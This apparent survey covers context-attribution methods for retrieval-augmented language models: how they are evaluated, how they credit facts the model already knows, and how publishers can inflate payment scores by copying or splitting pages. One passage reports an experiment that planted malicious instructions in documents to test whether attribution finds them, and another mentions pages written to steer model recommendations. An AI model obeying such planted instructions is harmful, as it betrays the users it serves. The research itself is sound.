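The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, not just the highest. We draw random sets of documents S₁, …, Sₘ, measure the value of each, and predict that value by adding up the scores of the documents in the set:

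LDS = ρ({v(S₁), …, v(Sₘ)}, {φ(S₁), …, φ(Sₘ)})

where φ(S) is the sum of the scores in S. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the sets in the right order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Documents in the prompt | Actual value | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 6 | 3 | 0 |
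| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C with A or B | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 | 4 |

If we count each of the eight sets once, the LDS is 0.86 for the Shapley values and 0.57 for leave-one-out. The Shapley values wrongly predict that C alone is worth more than A alone. Leave-one-out does worse because it predicts the same value for A and B together as for an empty prompt.

Neither test checks whether the amounts are right. For documents D and E, which are worth 10 together and nothing alone, leave-one-out gives 10 each and the Shapley value gives 5 each, yet both methods get an LDS of 0.82. The LDS also can't help choose among probabilities, logarithms and logits as the measured value, because all three rank the sets in the same order.

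### Why the tests favour some methods

Both tests take the effect of removing documents as the ground truth, so they favour methods that also remove documents. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, leave-one-out always gets the best possible top-1 drop, because it has already tried removing each document on its own. ContextCite fits its scores to prompts that leave out a random half of the sources, and the LDS usually draws its test prompts the same way.

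In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ContextCite had the highest LDS on the MS MARCO and Natural Questions question sets, while AttriBoT, a fast version of leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop.

This circularity is less damaging than it sounds, because ContextCite still has to predict the effects of removals that weren't used to fit it, and removal is the right standard if dependence means what would change without a document. But the kind of removal should match the question. The top-1 drop suits a publisher who wants to know what happens if one page disappears, while the LDS suits someone who wants to predict the effect of losing several pages at once. Removal tests also can't expose an error that the method shares with them. For example, if deleting one passage makes the next one misleading, both the method and the test will count the resulting change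 in the answer as dependence on the deleted passage.

The details of a test can favour a method too. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* describes a test that masks the input from the most to the least important part, then in the opposite order, and measures the area between the two curves. Several approximations of the Shapley value did about equally well, while ContextCite and MIRAGE scored about half as much or less. But the test examined each token of the answer separately, whereas the experimenters had run ContextCite and MIRAGE on the whole answer and spread the scores evenly over its tokens. ContextCite can also score a single token, so this result is weak evidence of its accuracy.

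### Relevance labels and their distractors

Human relevance labels avoid the circularity because people decide which documents contain the answer without running the model. But the labels measure whether a document supports the answer, not whether the model used it, and the results depend heavily on which other documents are in the list.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, built each prompt from two documents that gave different correct answers and filler documents that gave none. They measured each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen answer document above a randomly chosen filler document (0.5 is chance).

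When the fillers came from unrelated questions, two simple relevance measures, word matching and embedding similarity, had AUCs close to 1 with 24 documents, compared with 0.829 for leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues then used fillers that were about the same question but didn't contain the answer. With three documents, word matching fell to 0.444 and embedding similarity to 0.484, while leave-one-out reached 0.876. With 24 documents, leave-one-out still reached 0.824. The relevance measures had scored well in the first test only because the unrelated fillers were off topic. A retriever returns documents on the right topic, so results with unrelated fillers are almost no guide to how a method would perform in practice.

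In prompts with a lot of repeated information, Liu and colleagues also checked how many of the intended answers appeared in each method's top documents. Leave-one-out covered 79% of them and ContextCite about 75%, while a random ranking would have covered about 65%. Any document that contains a given answer counts, so a method isn't penalized for failing to credit the second copy of a fact.

A document without the correct answer can still influence what the model writes. Liu and colleagues set a threshold that about 5% of unrelated fillers would pass. When the model wrote its own answers, up to 37% of the fillers on the same topic passed it. When they scored a fixed text instead, the rate was close to the intended 5%. They note that these fillers may have shaped the freely written answers, so a method that credits them could be right even though this counts as an error under the labels.

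### Planted text

Researchers can also plant text in the prompt, so they know where a statement came from without relying on labels or removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents and collected the answers in which the model obeyed them. ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because a single passage changed the whole answer. ContextCite was much less reliable in the experiment described earlier, which used five copies of an instruction.

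Abbas and colleagues used their false dates and numbers to ask a harder question, whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory. They compared ten measures on the same claims from six models:

| Measure | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed value when all passages are removed | 0.79 |
| The same kind of comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
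| Leave-one-out, largest score of any passage | 0.61 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim, judged by another model | 0.51 |

ContextCite, tested on only one of the models, had an AUC of 0.51. The figures are rough, since each model produced only 6 to 70 claims from memory. They also don't show that leave-one-out and ContextCite measure dependence badly, because a claim taken from one passage can also get low scores if another passage repeats it.

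Another way to avoid the circularity is to check whether the scores are useful for something else. Liu and colleagues had a model answer each question several times with different documents, and used leave-one-out scores to avoid offering material it had already used. The model found 1.4 percentage points more of the correct answers this way than when they assumed it had used every document it saw. Using embedding similarity instead gave no improvement. The gain is small, but it is evidence that leave-one-out detects something about the model's use of documents that embedding similarity misses.

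### Ten documents, three models

Nematov and colleagues made the most direct comparison for retrieved documents. They used 100 general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions and 100 biomedical questions from BioASQ. Each question came with ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful, and one irrelevant. The models were Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3B. Ten documents are few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

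The first test measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced the exact Shapley values, with each sampling method allowed 32, 64 or 100 evaluations. KernelSHAP came closest, and ContextCite was a close second. With 100 evaluations, both had correlations above 0.95 with the exact values. Kendall's τ was lower, at more than 0.6 on Natural Questions and more than 0.7 on BioASQ. ContextCite came close even though its scores approximate Banzhaf values, so the choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf rules apparently matters little for ranking ten documents.

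That experiment tests only approximation. To test faithfulness, Nematov and colleagues removed every possible group of k documents in turn and found the group whose removal lowered the answer's log-probability most. They then measured what fraction of that group each method had ranked in its top k. The table gives the results for Mistral, alongside the fraction expected from random guessing.

| Method | Evaluations | Natural Questions, k = 2 | Natural Questions, k = 5 | BioASQ, k = 2 | BioASQ, k = 5 |
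|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Truncated sampling | 100 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| KernelSHAP | 32 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Random guess | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

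The test used only 100 questions, so differences of a few hundredths between the best methods are probably noise. Leave-one-out is clearly worse on Natural Questions, where it scored 0.52 to 0.62 across the three models, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 for exact Shapley values. At k = 5, it did only slightly better than guessing. It needs by far the least computation of the methods in the table, but 32 evaluations are practical for most purposes and gave KernelSHAP a large advantage over it. ContextCite had already reached 0.80 at k = 2 with 64 evaluations.

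Even exact Shapley values missed about a fifth of the most damaging documents. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to relationships between documents, like those in the contract example, where no single ranking is best for every k.

### Duplicates and two-step answers

Nematov and colleagues wrote 20 sets of questions and documents about invented places and people for each of three relationships between documents: redundancy, complementarity and synergy. They put the two useful documents first in the prompt, followed by eight unhelpful ones, then repeated the test with the first two swapped.

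When the two useful documents contained the same information, the first one consistently got the higher score. The experiment doesn't show whether this is a fault in the scoring. As the example about touching elbows showed, swapping the documents also changed the wording of the answer, so the first document may have scored higher because the answer used its wording. Scoring the same answer with the documents in both orders would separate the effect of position from that of wording.

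When an answer required two steps, the document containing the final answer scored higher than the one needed for the first step, which Nematov and colleagues conclude all the methods undervalue. One question was about the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. Document A identifies the actor as Lyra Vael, and document B gives Lyra Vael's salary as about 50 million credits per project. B scored higher whichever document came first, and the same pattern appeared on all three models.

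The value function explains most of this. The answer names Lyra Vael and then states the salary, and B contains nearly all of those words. Because the answer is fixed, the model already has the name in its context when it scores the salary. A can therefore help only with the name, which B also contains. Suppose A alone adds 4 to the answer's log-probability, all for the name, B alone adds 3 for the name and 6 for the salary, and together they add 10. The Shapley values are then 2.5 for A and 7.5 for B.

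These scores are right for this value function, and they aren't obviously wrong as a description of the model. As with the weather in Savrak, the model can guess the missing link, so A becomes essential only if other documents give other actors' salaries. Even then, scoring the fixed answer would understate A's importance, because that answer gives the model the correct name before it predicts the salary. A value function based on newly written answers would measure the full loss, since without A the model might choose the wrong actor and report the wrong salary.

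### The order of the documents

The effect of a document's position is hard to isolate because good retrievers put useful documents first. *CITECHOICE* (2026) tested this effect on citations rather than attribution scores. In ordinary searches, the first result was cited 42.3 percentage points more often than the fifth. When the experimenters replayed saved searches and moved a document above its competitor, its citation rate rose by only 7.9 points. A follow-up with 56 new pairs found no average change, with a margin of 5.4 points either way. Most of the original gap therefore came from something other than position, presumably document quality.

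Attribution scores show a similar pattern when the documents are short and only some are useful. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, one set of prompts began with five randomly chosen documents and ended with the five retrieved ones. On average, scores were higher for the later documents in all 18 combinations of retriever, model and dataset, so content mattered more than position.

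Order seems to matter more when sources disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports Shapley-based shares of credit for conflicting pieces of evidence after shuffling their order. For ambiguous questions with up to four pieces, the first received 59% of the credit on Llama 3.1 8B and 55% on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 25% under an equal split among four. Part of this gap may arise because some questions had fewer than four pieces, which would lower the averages for later positions. But a large effect is plausible, since several documents offer usable answers and the model has to choose one.

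Attention scores are especially sensitive to the order of the documents. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) compares attention-based rankings of the same documents in five different orders. Kendall's τ between the ranking from the usual order and those from the shuffled orders was at most 0.285, where 1 would mean that order had no effect. Subtracting the attention that documents receive regardless of the question roughly doubled the agreement, but it was still far from perfect. These scores measured relevance to a question, not influence on an answer, so the figures may not apply exactly to influence, but they are still a good reason to distrust small differences in raw attention between documents.

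### Longer lists and smaller scores

A document's score also depends on how many others the model receives. Liu and colleagues counted a document as used if its leave-one-out score passed a threshold, and found that the fraction used was proportional to n^−0.68, where n is the number of documents the model received. Doubling n multiplies this fraction by 0.62, so the number of documents used rises by only about 25%. Increasing n from 3 to 24 roughly doubles the number used.

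Liu and colleagues interpret this as a basic limit on the model's attention, but their evidence is too weak to establish that. They rescaled each answer's positive scores to shares of a total, and the average share has to shrink as the list grows. The estimate also ranged from −0.43 to −0.67 depending on how often the documents repeated the answer, and a different way of measuring use in the same paper gave about −0.1. With that second measure, replacing a document with neutral text of the same length gave almost the same result as deleting it (−0.11 and −0.10), so the shift in later documents' positions doesn't seem to drive leave-one-out scores.

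A fixed cutoff, such as counting every document with a share above 10%, means different things for a list of five documents and a list of 50. The unscaled fall in log-probability is a better measure for comparing documents across lists of different lengths.

### Choosing a method

For ranking about ten documents, KernelSHAP or ContextCite with 64 to 100 evaluations seems the best choice. For payments based on a short list, exact Shapley values are worth computing. Leave-one-out remains the right method for measuring the effect of removing one document, and it may come to need less computation for long lists. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how few model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, with a mathematical guarantee that holds under a stability condition.

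The table compares the three families for a list of ten documents.

| | Removal | Averaging over subsets | Gradients and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Leave-one-out, ContextCite | Shapley value, KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients, average attention, AT2 |
| Access | Token probabilities, or text alone with noisier scores | Token probabilities, or text alone with noisier scores | The model's weights or internal calculations |
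| Evaluations per answer | 11 for leave-one-out, 32 to 256 for ContextCite | 1,024 for exact values, about 100 for KernelSHAP | Under one forward pass for AT2 after training, typically 20 to 300 forward and backward passes for integrated gradients |
| Faithfulness found | Leave-one-out is best for single removals but weak for groups; ContextCite has the highest LDS | Exact values find 70% to 82% of the most damaging documents | Integrated gradients and average attention vary greatly between models; AT2 roughly matches ContextCite |
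| Axioms met | All except efficiency for leave-one-out, and approximately the same for ContextCite without its penalty | All four for exact values; efficiency and additivity for KernelSHAP, with the others approximate | Efficiency and additivity for integrated gradients, none guaranteed for attention |
| Main failure | Leave-one-out gives duplicates no credit; ContextCite struggles when many documents repeat a fact | Cost grows quickly with the number of documents | Accuracy on one model doesn't carry over to another |

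## Documents that repeat what the model already knows

A document can support an answer and still score near zero if the model already learned the fact in training, as with a page naming Berlin as Germany's capital. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller point out that such a low score may mean either that the page is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it.

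### How little may be left to divide

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(D) − v(∅), so the value the model achieves from memory, v(∅), is not divided among the documents. The table compares two questions, each with two documents. The value is the probability of the original answer, and the documents' effects are additive.

| | Fact the model knows | Fact the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
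| Value with no documents | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Value with both documents | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Amount to divide | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Scores | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.62 and 0.31 |
| Scores rescaled to 100% | 67% and 33% | 67% and 33% |

The documents for the unknown fact contributed 31 times as much, but the percentages are identical. If each question earns a dollar and the platform rescales the scores for each answer separately, the top document gets 67 cents in both cases. If the platform adds up the scores first and then divides the two dollars, the top document for the known fact gets 4 cents and the one for the unknown fact gets $1.29. Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose this kind of pooling for subscription revenue, but not for revenue from single questions.

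Rescaling also magnifies errors. Overestimating the top document's score by 0.01 raises its share from 67% to 75% for the known fact but barely changes it for the unknown one. Publishing v(∅) and v(D) next to the percentages would show how much credit was divided among the documents.

Some methods remove the baseline before the calculation starts. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) sets the value of no documents to 0 and the value of the full list to 1. It tells the model to ignore its world knowledge, then gives each set of documents a value of 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model sometimes uses its knowledge anyway, and a single such answer can give a set of useless documents the same value as the full list. The method therefore ignores the largest 1% of shortfalls when it checks whether any set of documents received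 less credit than the value it could produce alone.

### Putting the facts into the weights

It is usually hard to know which facts a model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching a model new material and comparing its attribution scores before and after.

The experiment used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and two collections of documents. The researchers fine-tuned each of three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) on one collection and kept the other out of training. For each question, they selected three relevant passages from each collection, shuffled them, and had GPT-4o join all six into one readable text. Passages from the training collection counted as "known" to the fine-tuned model, and the rest as "new". With no passages in the prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to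 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

The experiment covered ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, and used four metrics, each with a maximum of 1:

| Metric | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model context attribution score | Before fine-tuning, whether the top passages are enough to answer correctly and whether removing them does harm | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Cross-model context attribution consistency | How far a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning agree, with most weight on the top places | 0.34 to 0.56 |
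| Attribution preservation score | The harmonic mean of the two metrics above | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Source separation precision | The fraction of passages that the scores correctly identify as known or new | About 0.5 |

The base-model score uses the accuracy the model gains from having all six passages. For Llama, the passage TracLLM ranked first recovered half of this gain on its own, and removing it eliminated three quarters of the gain. The score is the geometric mean of these two fractions, which here is 0.61. TracLLM had the best base-model score in seven of the nine combinations of model and number of top passages.

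TracLLM's rankings, however, changed a great deal after fine-tuning. Their consistency was only 0.34 to 0.37, close to the average of about 0.33 for two unrelated rankings of six passages. The experiment had no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the change may be noise or a general effect of fine-tuning.

The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after fine-tuning, as measures of dependence should when the model relies less on the passages. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, because they don't use the answer's probability.

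To test source separation, Trinh and colleagues converted the scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage "new" if it had at least a sixth of the total score and "known" otherwise. For the other two methods, they also considered how well the model answered with no passages. The best result was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.5.

This shows that nobody should use these scores to tell where the model's knowledge came from, not that they measure dependence badly. The test kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without passages and the original model got wrong. On these questions, the fine-tuned model may depend on the new passages no more than on the known ones. If all six passages score zero, the rules label them all "known", which is right half the time, so a perfect measure of dependence could get 0.5. The paper also describes the questions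 and answers as part of the training material, so the models may have learned the answers rather than the facts in the known passages.

The usual tests of faithfulness can't resolve the ambiguity either. ContextCite's LDS was between 0.77 and 0.97 on five other datasets, so it predicted the effects of removals well. But removing a page has almost no effect whether the page is irrelevant or the model already knows what it says.

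### Is the low score a mistake?

On one reading, the low score is correct because the answer didn't depend on the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take this view. If a model makes a statement from what it learned in training, they want attribution to show this by crediting no part of the prompt.

The low score can also be read as a fault, because the document contains knowledge that the answer uses. Trinh and colleagues distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge in it, and argue that a passage that contributes to an answer still does so after the model has learned the same thing. Their consistency metric is based on this view, and penalizes a method whose rankings change when the model's knowledge changes.

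Models often seem to use documents that repeat what they already know, which makes the second reading harder to dismiss. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize, from a model's internal activity, whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. In the training examples, only one of the two could supply the answer. When both could, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt.

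The classifier attributed 92% of answers to memory when the passage was irrelevant, so it wasn't just detecting that the prompt contained a passage. But its accuracy fell to 0.72 when an unrelated passage contained the words of the answer, so the 87.1% may be too high. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in two older models. In Llama 2, the measured effect of stored knowledge about a question's subject was about a fifth as large when a passage supplied the answer.

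Asking the model whether it used a document doesn't settle whether it did. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked models for the capital of France and then asked where the answer came from. The models answered "Paris" either way, but reported "context" if the document stated the fact and "knowledge" if the document was irrelevant. Deleting or replacing the document after the answer never changed the report, but replacing the model's stored calculations for the question and answer with those from another run always did. The report therefore depends on a trace left during answering, but the study leaves open whether that trace records that the model used the document or only that it was available.

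An irrelevant page can stop a model from using what it knows, which complicates both readings. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models disregarded a known answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained an unrelated passage. Current models may well do better. Where this happens, v(∅) overstates what the model can contribute from memory when it is also given documents.

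Suppose the probability of "Berlin" is 0.98 with no documents, 0.60 with only an irrelevant page, and 0.99 whenever the Berlin document is present. The Shapley value is 0.20 for the Berlin document and −0.19 for the irrelevant page. These add up to 0.01, as efficiency requires, but the Berlin document gets substantial credit for reversing the drop in probability that the irrelevant page causes.

### Audits, readers and payments

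An auditor who wants to know whether a document changed an answer should accept a low score for one that repeats what the model already knows. A higher score would credit the document even if the answer would have been the same without it. Finding out where the knowledge came from requires a separate test. *SMA* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs only the system's outputs and a way to switch retrieval on and off. It changes words in the input, measures how the output responds, and classifies the material as coming from training, from retrieval or from neither. A fact that appears in both the training data and the retrieved documents doesn't fit any one of these classes.

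A reader checking an answer needs the second reading, because the Berlin document is the page to open even if the model didn't need it. The best way to find that page is to test which documents support the answer. Dependence scores can still help expose errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model the sources with the highest ContextCite scores and asked whether they supported its answer. This predicted which answers were correct better than giving the model the whole context did. But if the model answered from memory, the highest-scoring source may have had almost no effect on the answer, so that source's failure to support it is only weak evidence of an error.

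Payment is harder to settle, because it depends on what the platform is paying for. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) propose paying publishers for each fact or comment that an answer cites. They calculate payments for a reader who "begins knowing nothing", so a page earns the same for a fact whether or not the model knew it. They tested the scheme on 1,974 searches about a war that was in the news that weekend. A model trained earlier would have known few of those facts, so allowing for its knowledge would probably have made little difference, but it would matter much more for encyclopedias and textbooks.

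If a platform pays only for what retrieved pages add, it should use the first reading and pay the unscaled amounts. But the platform can then stop paying for a fact by training its next model on the page that states it. In the table above, this would reduce the amount to divide from 0.93 to 0.03. The first reading therefore seems fair only if publishers are also paid for training; otherwise the second reading is better. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes one possible way to pay them, which computes Shapley values for the owners of training data.

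### Giving the model a share

A compromise is to treat the model as another player and divide the whole value v(D), including the part the model could supply from memory, among the model and the documents. The resulting shares depend on how removing the model is defined.

One version treats only the model's stored knowledge as a player. Removing it would leave a model that can read but doesn't know the fact. Suppose such a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0 without the Berlin document and 0.97 with it, while the ordinary model gives 0.98 without it and 0.99 with it. The document adds 0.97 if it joins before the stored knowledge and 0.01 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.49, and the stored knowledge gets 0.50. With one document, the document's value is exactly halfway between the two readings, which are what it adds to the model's knowledge (0.01) and what it provides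 without that knowledge (0.97).

This treats memory and the document as two redundant sources of the same fact, which seems right. The difficulty is removing a fact from a model. Trinh and colleagues came close by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, but a platform doesn't have such a pair for every fact. Telling the model to ignore its memory is easy, but Harris and colleagues found it unreliable.

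The other version removes the entire model, so the documents are worth nothing without it. This is easy to calculate but gives the documents much less credit, because a document earns credit only if it joins after the model, and a redundant document must also join before its duplicates. In the contract example, where A and B repeat each other, the model gets 6 of the 10 points, C's score falls from 4 to 2, and A's and B's scores each fall from 3 to 1.

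The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose eight documents each state the same fact. In the first version, if the model also knows the fact and any one of the nine sources is enough for a full answer, stored knowledge gets one ninth of the value. In the second, if the model doesn't know the fact and any one document is enough, the model gets eight ninths. Each additional document stating the fact would then raise the platform's share, even though the platform contributed nothing more.

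*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It computes Shapley values for the words of the question and the parts of the image to measure how far the model relies on language alone. A platform could similarly treat the question as a player alongside the documents, and the question's score would then include what the model can answer from memory. The question is easier to remove than the model's stored knowledge, but without it the model would seldom answer correctly from the documents, so the scores would resemble those from removing the whole model.

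Revenue-sharing proposals usually set the platform's share by a rate instead. Ye and Yoganarasimhan let the platform keep a fixed fraction and divide the rest among the documents. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025), the platform chooses the fraction it passes on, taking into account how that choice affects the amount of content that creators produce and share. A fixed rate doesn't measure what the model contributed, but the platform can't increase its share by retrieving more copies of a page.

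## How publishers, platforms and developers can shift the scores

When payment depends on a score, publishers have a reason to raise it and the companies that pay them have a reason to lower it. How they can change the score depends on what the payment scheme measures, and existing schemes measure very different things.

### What the schemes measure in late 2026

Some schemes count crawls, which are visits by software that copies pages for AI companies. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes a service that lets website owners charge AI crawlers for each visit. Cloudflare's later *Making AI search smarter* calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because a crawler may fetch a page once for use in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly without the page being used in any.

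Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced the beta of a newer service on 30 September, which pays publishers each time their content is used instead. AI companies report their own use of a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing. PPC Land reports that in earlier experiments Cloudflare worked with Ceramic.ai, which pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. If every appearance earns the same fee, the retrieved pages split the money equally, regardless of how much each one added to the answer.

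Google is piloting payments to websites whose content "meaningfully contributes" to the freshness and factuality of AI answers, according to Erickson's *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that publishers who join see a monthly sum but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Microsoft promises to pay publishers in its marketplace "on delivered value", as Search Engine Roundtable reports in *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace*. Microsoft was still working out its pricing when Digiday asked whether this meant payment per query or per token. Patel and colleagues name Gist among the search engines that promise to pay their sources, but they found no clear evidence that the industry's payments depend on how relevant a source was to the answer.

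The sums paid vary as much as the measures. Rijo (2026) reports in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* that direct deals can be worth up to $50 million a year but go mostly to the largest publishers. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thinks the big deals are slowing down, which would leave other publishers more dependent on schemes that measure use.

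Each measure rewards different behavior. A publisher paid per crawl could spread one article over several pages. If it is paid per appearance, it only needs to get its pages retrieved. Payment for contribution should be harder to exploit, but that depends on the scoring rule.

### Influence and score

A publisher can raise its score honestly by making a page more useful. In the contract example, pages A and B both give the renewal date, worth 6, and page C gives the price, worth 4, so the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4. If B's owner adds the price, the scores become 3 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. B deserves the higher score because it can now supply the whole answer.

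Other changes raise a publisher's score without raising its contribution to the answer. We can identify them by computing v for whole publishers instead of single pages. If A's owner puts a second copy of A online, every combination of publishers can still provide as much of the answer as before, so any change in their payments comes from the scoring rule.

A page can also gain real influence over an answer without improving it, for example through text that leads a model to recommend a product. A score based on the probability of the answer will rightly rise, because the answer does depend on the page. Whether the publisher should earn anything for this influence is a separate question, which only a value function that measures answer quality can take into account.

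### Copying a page

Suppose the retriever returns A, its copy A′, B and C. A, A′ and B now share the 6 points for the renewal date, so each gets 2. The Shapley total of A's owner rises from 3 to 4 and B's score falls from 3 to 2, although the reader sees the same answer.

| Rule | A's owner, no copy | A's owner, one copy | A's owner, two copies | B, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
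| Banzhaf | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled to 10 | 3 | 3.53 | 3.21 | 1.76 |
| Equal split within a cluster of A, its copies and B | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Owen, with known owners | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The Banzhaf value gives A's owner no reason to make a copy, but the copy still halves B's score. The scores then add up to only 8.5, because C gets 4 and the three pages with the date get 1.5 each. If the platform rescales them to 10, A's owner again gains from copying, and C's score rises to 4.71 although its owner did nothing.

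Clustering similar pages doesn't necessarily prevent the owner's gain. If the cluster contains only A and A′, the owner's total stays at 3. But B states the same fact, so a method that groups pages by meaning may well include it too. An equal split then gives each page 2, the same as the ordinary Shapley value. The Owen value prevents the gain only if the platform knows that A and A′ have the same owner. If A′ appears on a website registered under another name, the owner's total goes back up to 4.

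### When copying pays

Han and colleagues prove that the result for the Shapley value holds much more generally, under two conditions. The value function must be submodular, meaning that a document never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever T contains S and i is in neither

Copies must also be perfect substitutes, meaning that a copy adds as much as the original to any set that has neither, and adds nothing to a set that already has one. Under these conditions, each extra copy raises the owner's Shapley total or leaves it unchanged. The first copy brings the largest gain, and as the number of copies grows, the total approaches v({i}), the document's value on its own. Under the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, the total never exceeds its original level and eventually approaches zero.

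When documents join the prompt one at a time, only the first of the identical copies adds anything. With more copies, the first tends to join earlier, when fewer other documents are there to make it redundant. With k copies, A's owner gets 6 × (k + 1)/(k + 2), which approaches 6 as k grows.

C already scores 4, its full value on its own, so its owner gains nothing by copying it. Copying therefore helps only publishers whose information is also available elsewhere. If B's owner responds by copying B, both owners return to 3, and the prompt contains two extra pages that add no information.

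Real copies won't meet the second condition exactly, because repeating a fact can make a model slightly more confident, and a publisher may reword a copy to avoid detection. Han and colleagues show that small differences have little effect on the owner's gain. If each reworded copy adds at most ε to a set that already contains another version, and is otherwise worth the same as an exact copy, the owner gains at most (k + 1)ε more than from exact copies.

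The theorem applies directly to MaxShapley. Han and colleagues illustrate their results with a facility-placement problem. Each customer uses the best available site, and v is the sum of the customers' benefits. Patel and colleagues use the same formula, with key points in place of customers and documents in place of sites. In a test with ten sites, the owner's Shapley total rose steadily as the number of copies increased from 0 to 50.

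Under Patel and colleagues' formula, a near-duplicate doesn't raise the total, but its owner can still take a larger share. Their claim that the formula avoids over-rewarding near-duplicates therefore holds only for the total. Their variant that rewards confirmation is more vulnerable to duplication. If each extra page confirming the renewal date adds half as much value as the first, one copy raises the score of A's owner from 4.5 to 8.

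The MaxShapley paper's full title includes "Towards Incentive-compatible Generative Search". Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if participants do best by behaving as its designers intend. The paper's theorems cover how to calculate the scores, not how publishers would respond to them. Incentive compatibility is thus an aim of the work, and the method doesn't achieve it if copies count as separate sources.

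Copies can do more damage by pushing other pages out of the retrieved list. If the retriever returns only three pages and A′ takes B's place, A's owner gets all 6 points for the date under both the Shapley and Owen values. No scoring rule can correct this, because B is no longer in the list.

### Splitting a page

An owner can raise its total score by splitting a page that an answer can't do without, if the answer then needs both parts. Suppose documents D and E are worth 10 together and nothing alone, so each gets 5. If E's owner moves part of E to a new page and the answer now requires all three pages, each gets 3.33. The owner's total rises from 5 to 6.67, and D's score falls to 3.33.

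This case lies outside Han and colleagues' theorem, because E adds more when D is already there. Copying E would have lowered the owner's total to 3.33. Splitting E helps because the owner's contribution now comes only when the second half joins the prompt, and by then D is more likely to be there already. The results are reversed for A, whose fact also appears on a rival page. Splitting A into two halves that are useless separately lowers its owner's total from 3 to 2.

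The Banzhaf value still gives the owner 5, but rescaling the scores to add up to 10 brings the owner's total back to 6.67. The Owen value keeps the total at 5.

Splitting is risky because the retriever may find one half and miss the other. If it finds each page independently with probability p, and always finds D, the owner's expected total changes from 5p to 6.67p², so splitting is profitable only if p is above 0.75. Many platforms cut pages into passages before retrieval, which can have the same effect without any action by the publisher. If a platform scores passages and adds up the scores by page, passage length affects who gets paid.

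### Writing for the model

A publisher can also try to write text that AI search engines favor. In experiments on 2023 systems, the three kinds of edit that worked best were adding quotations, adding statistics and citing sources. Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Scoring Without the Engine*, retested these edits on ten families of current models, comparing each with neutral filler of the same length so that longer pages had no advantage. None made a page more likely to be cited.

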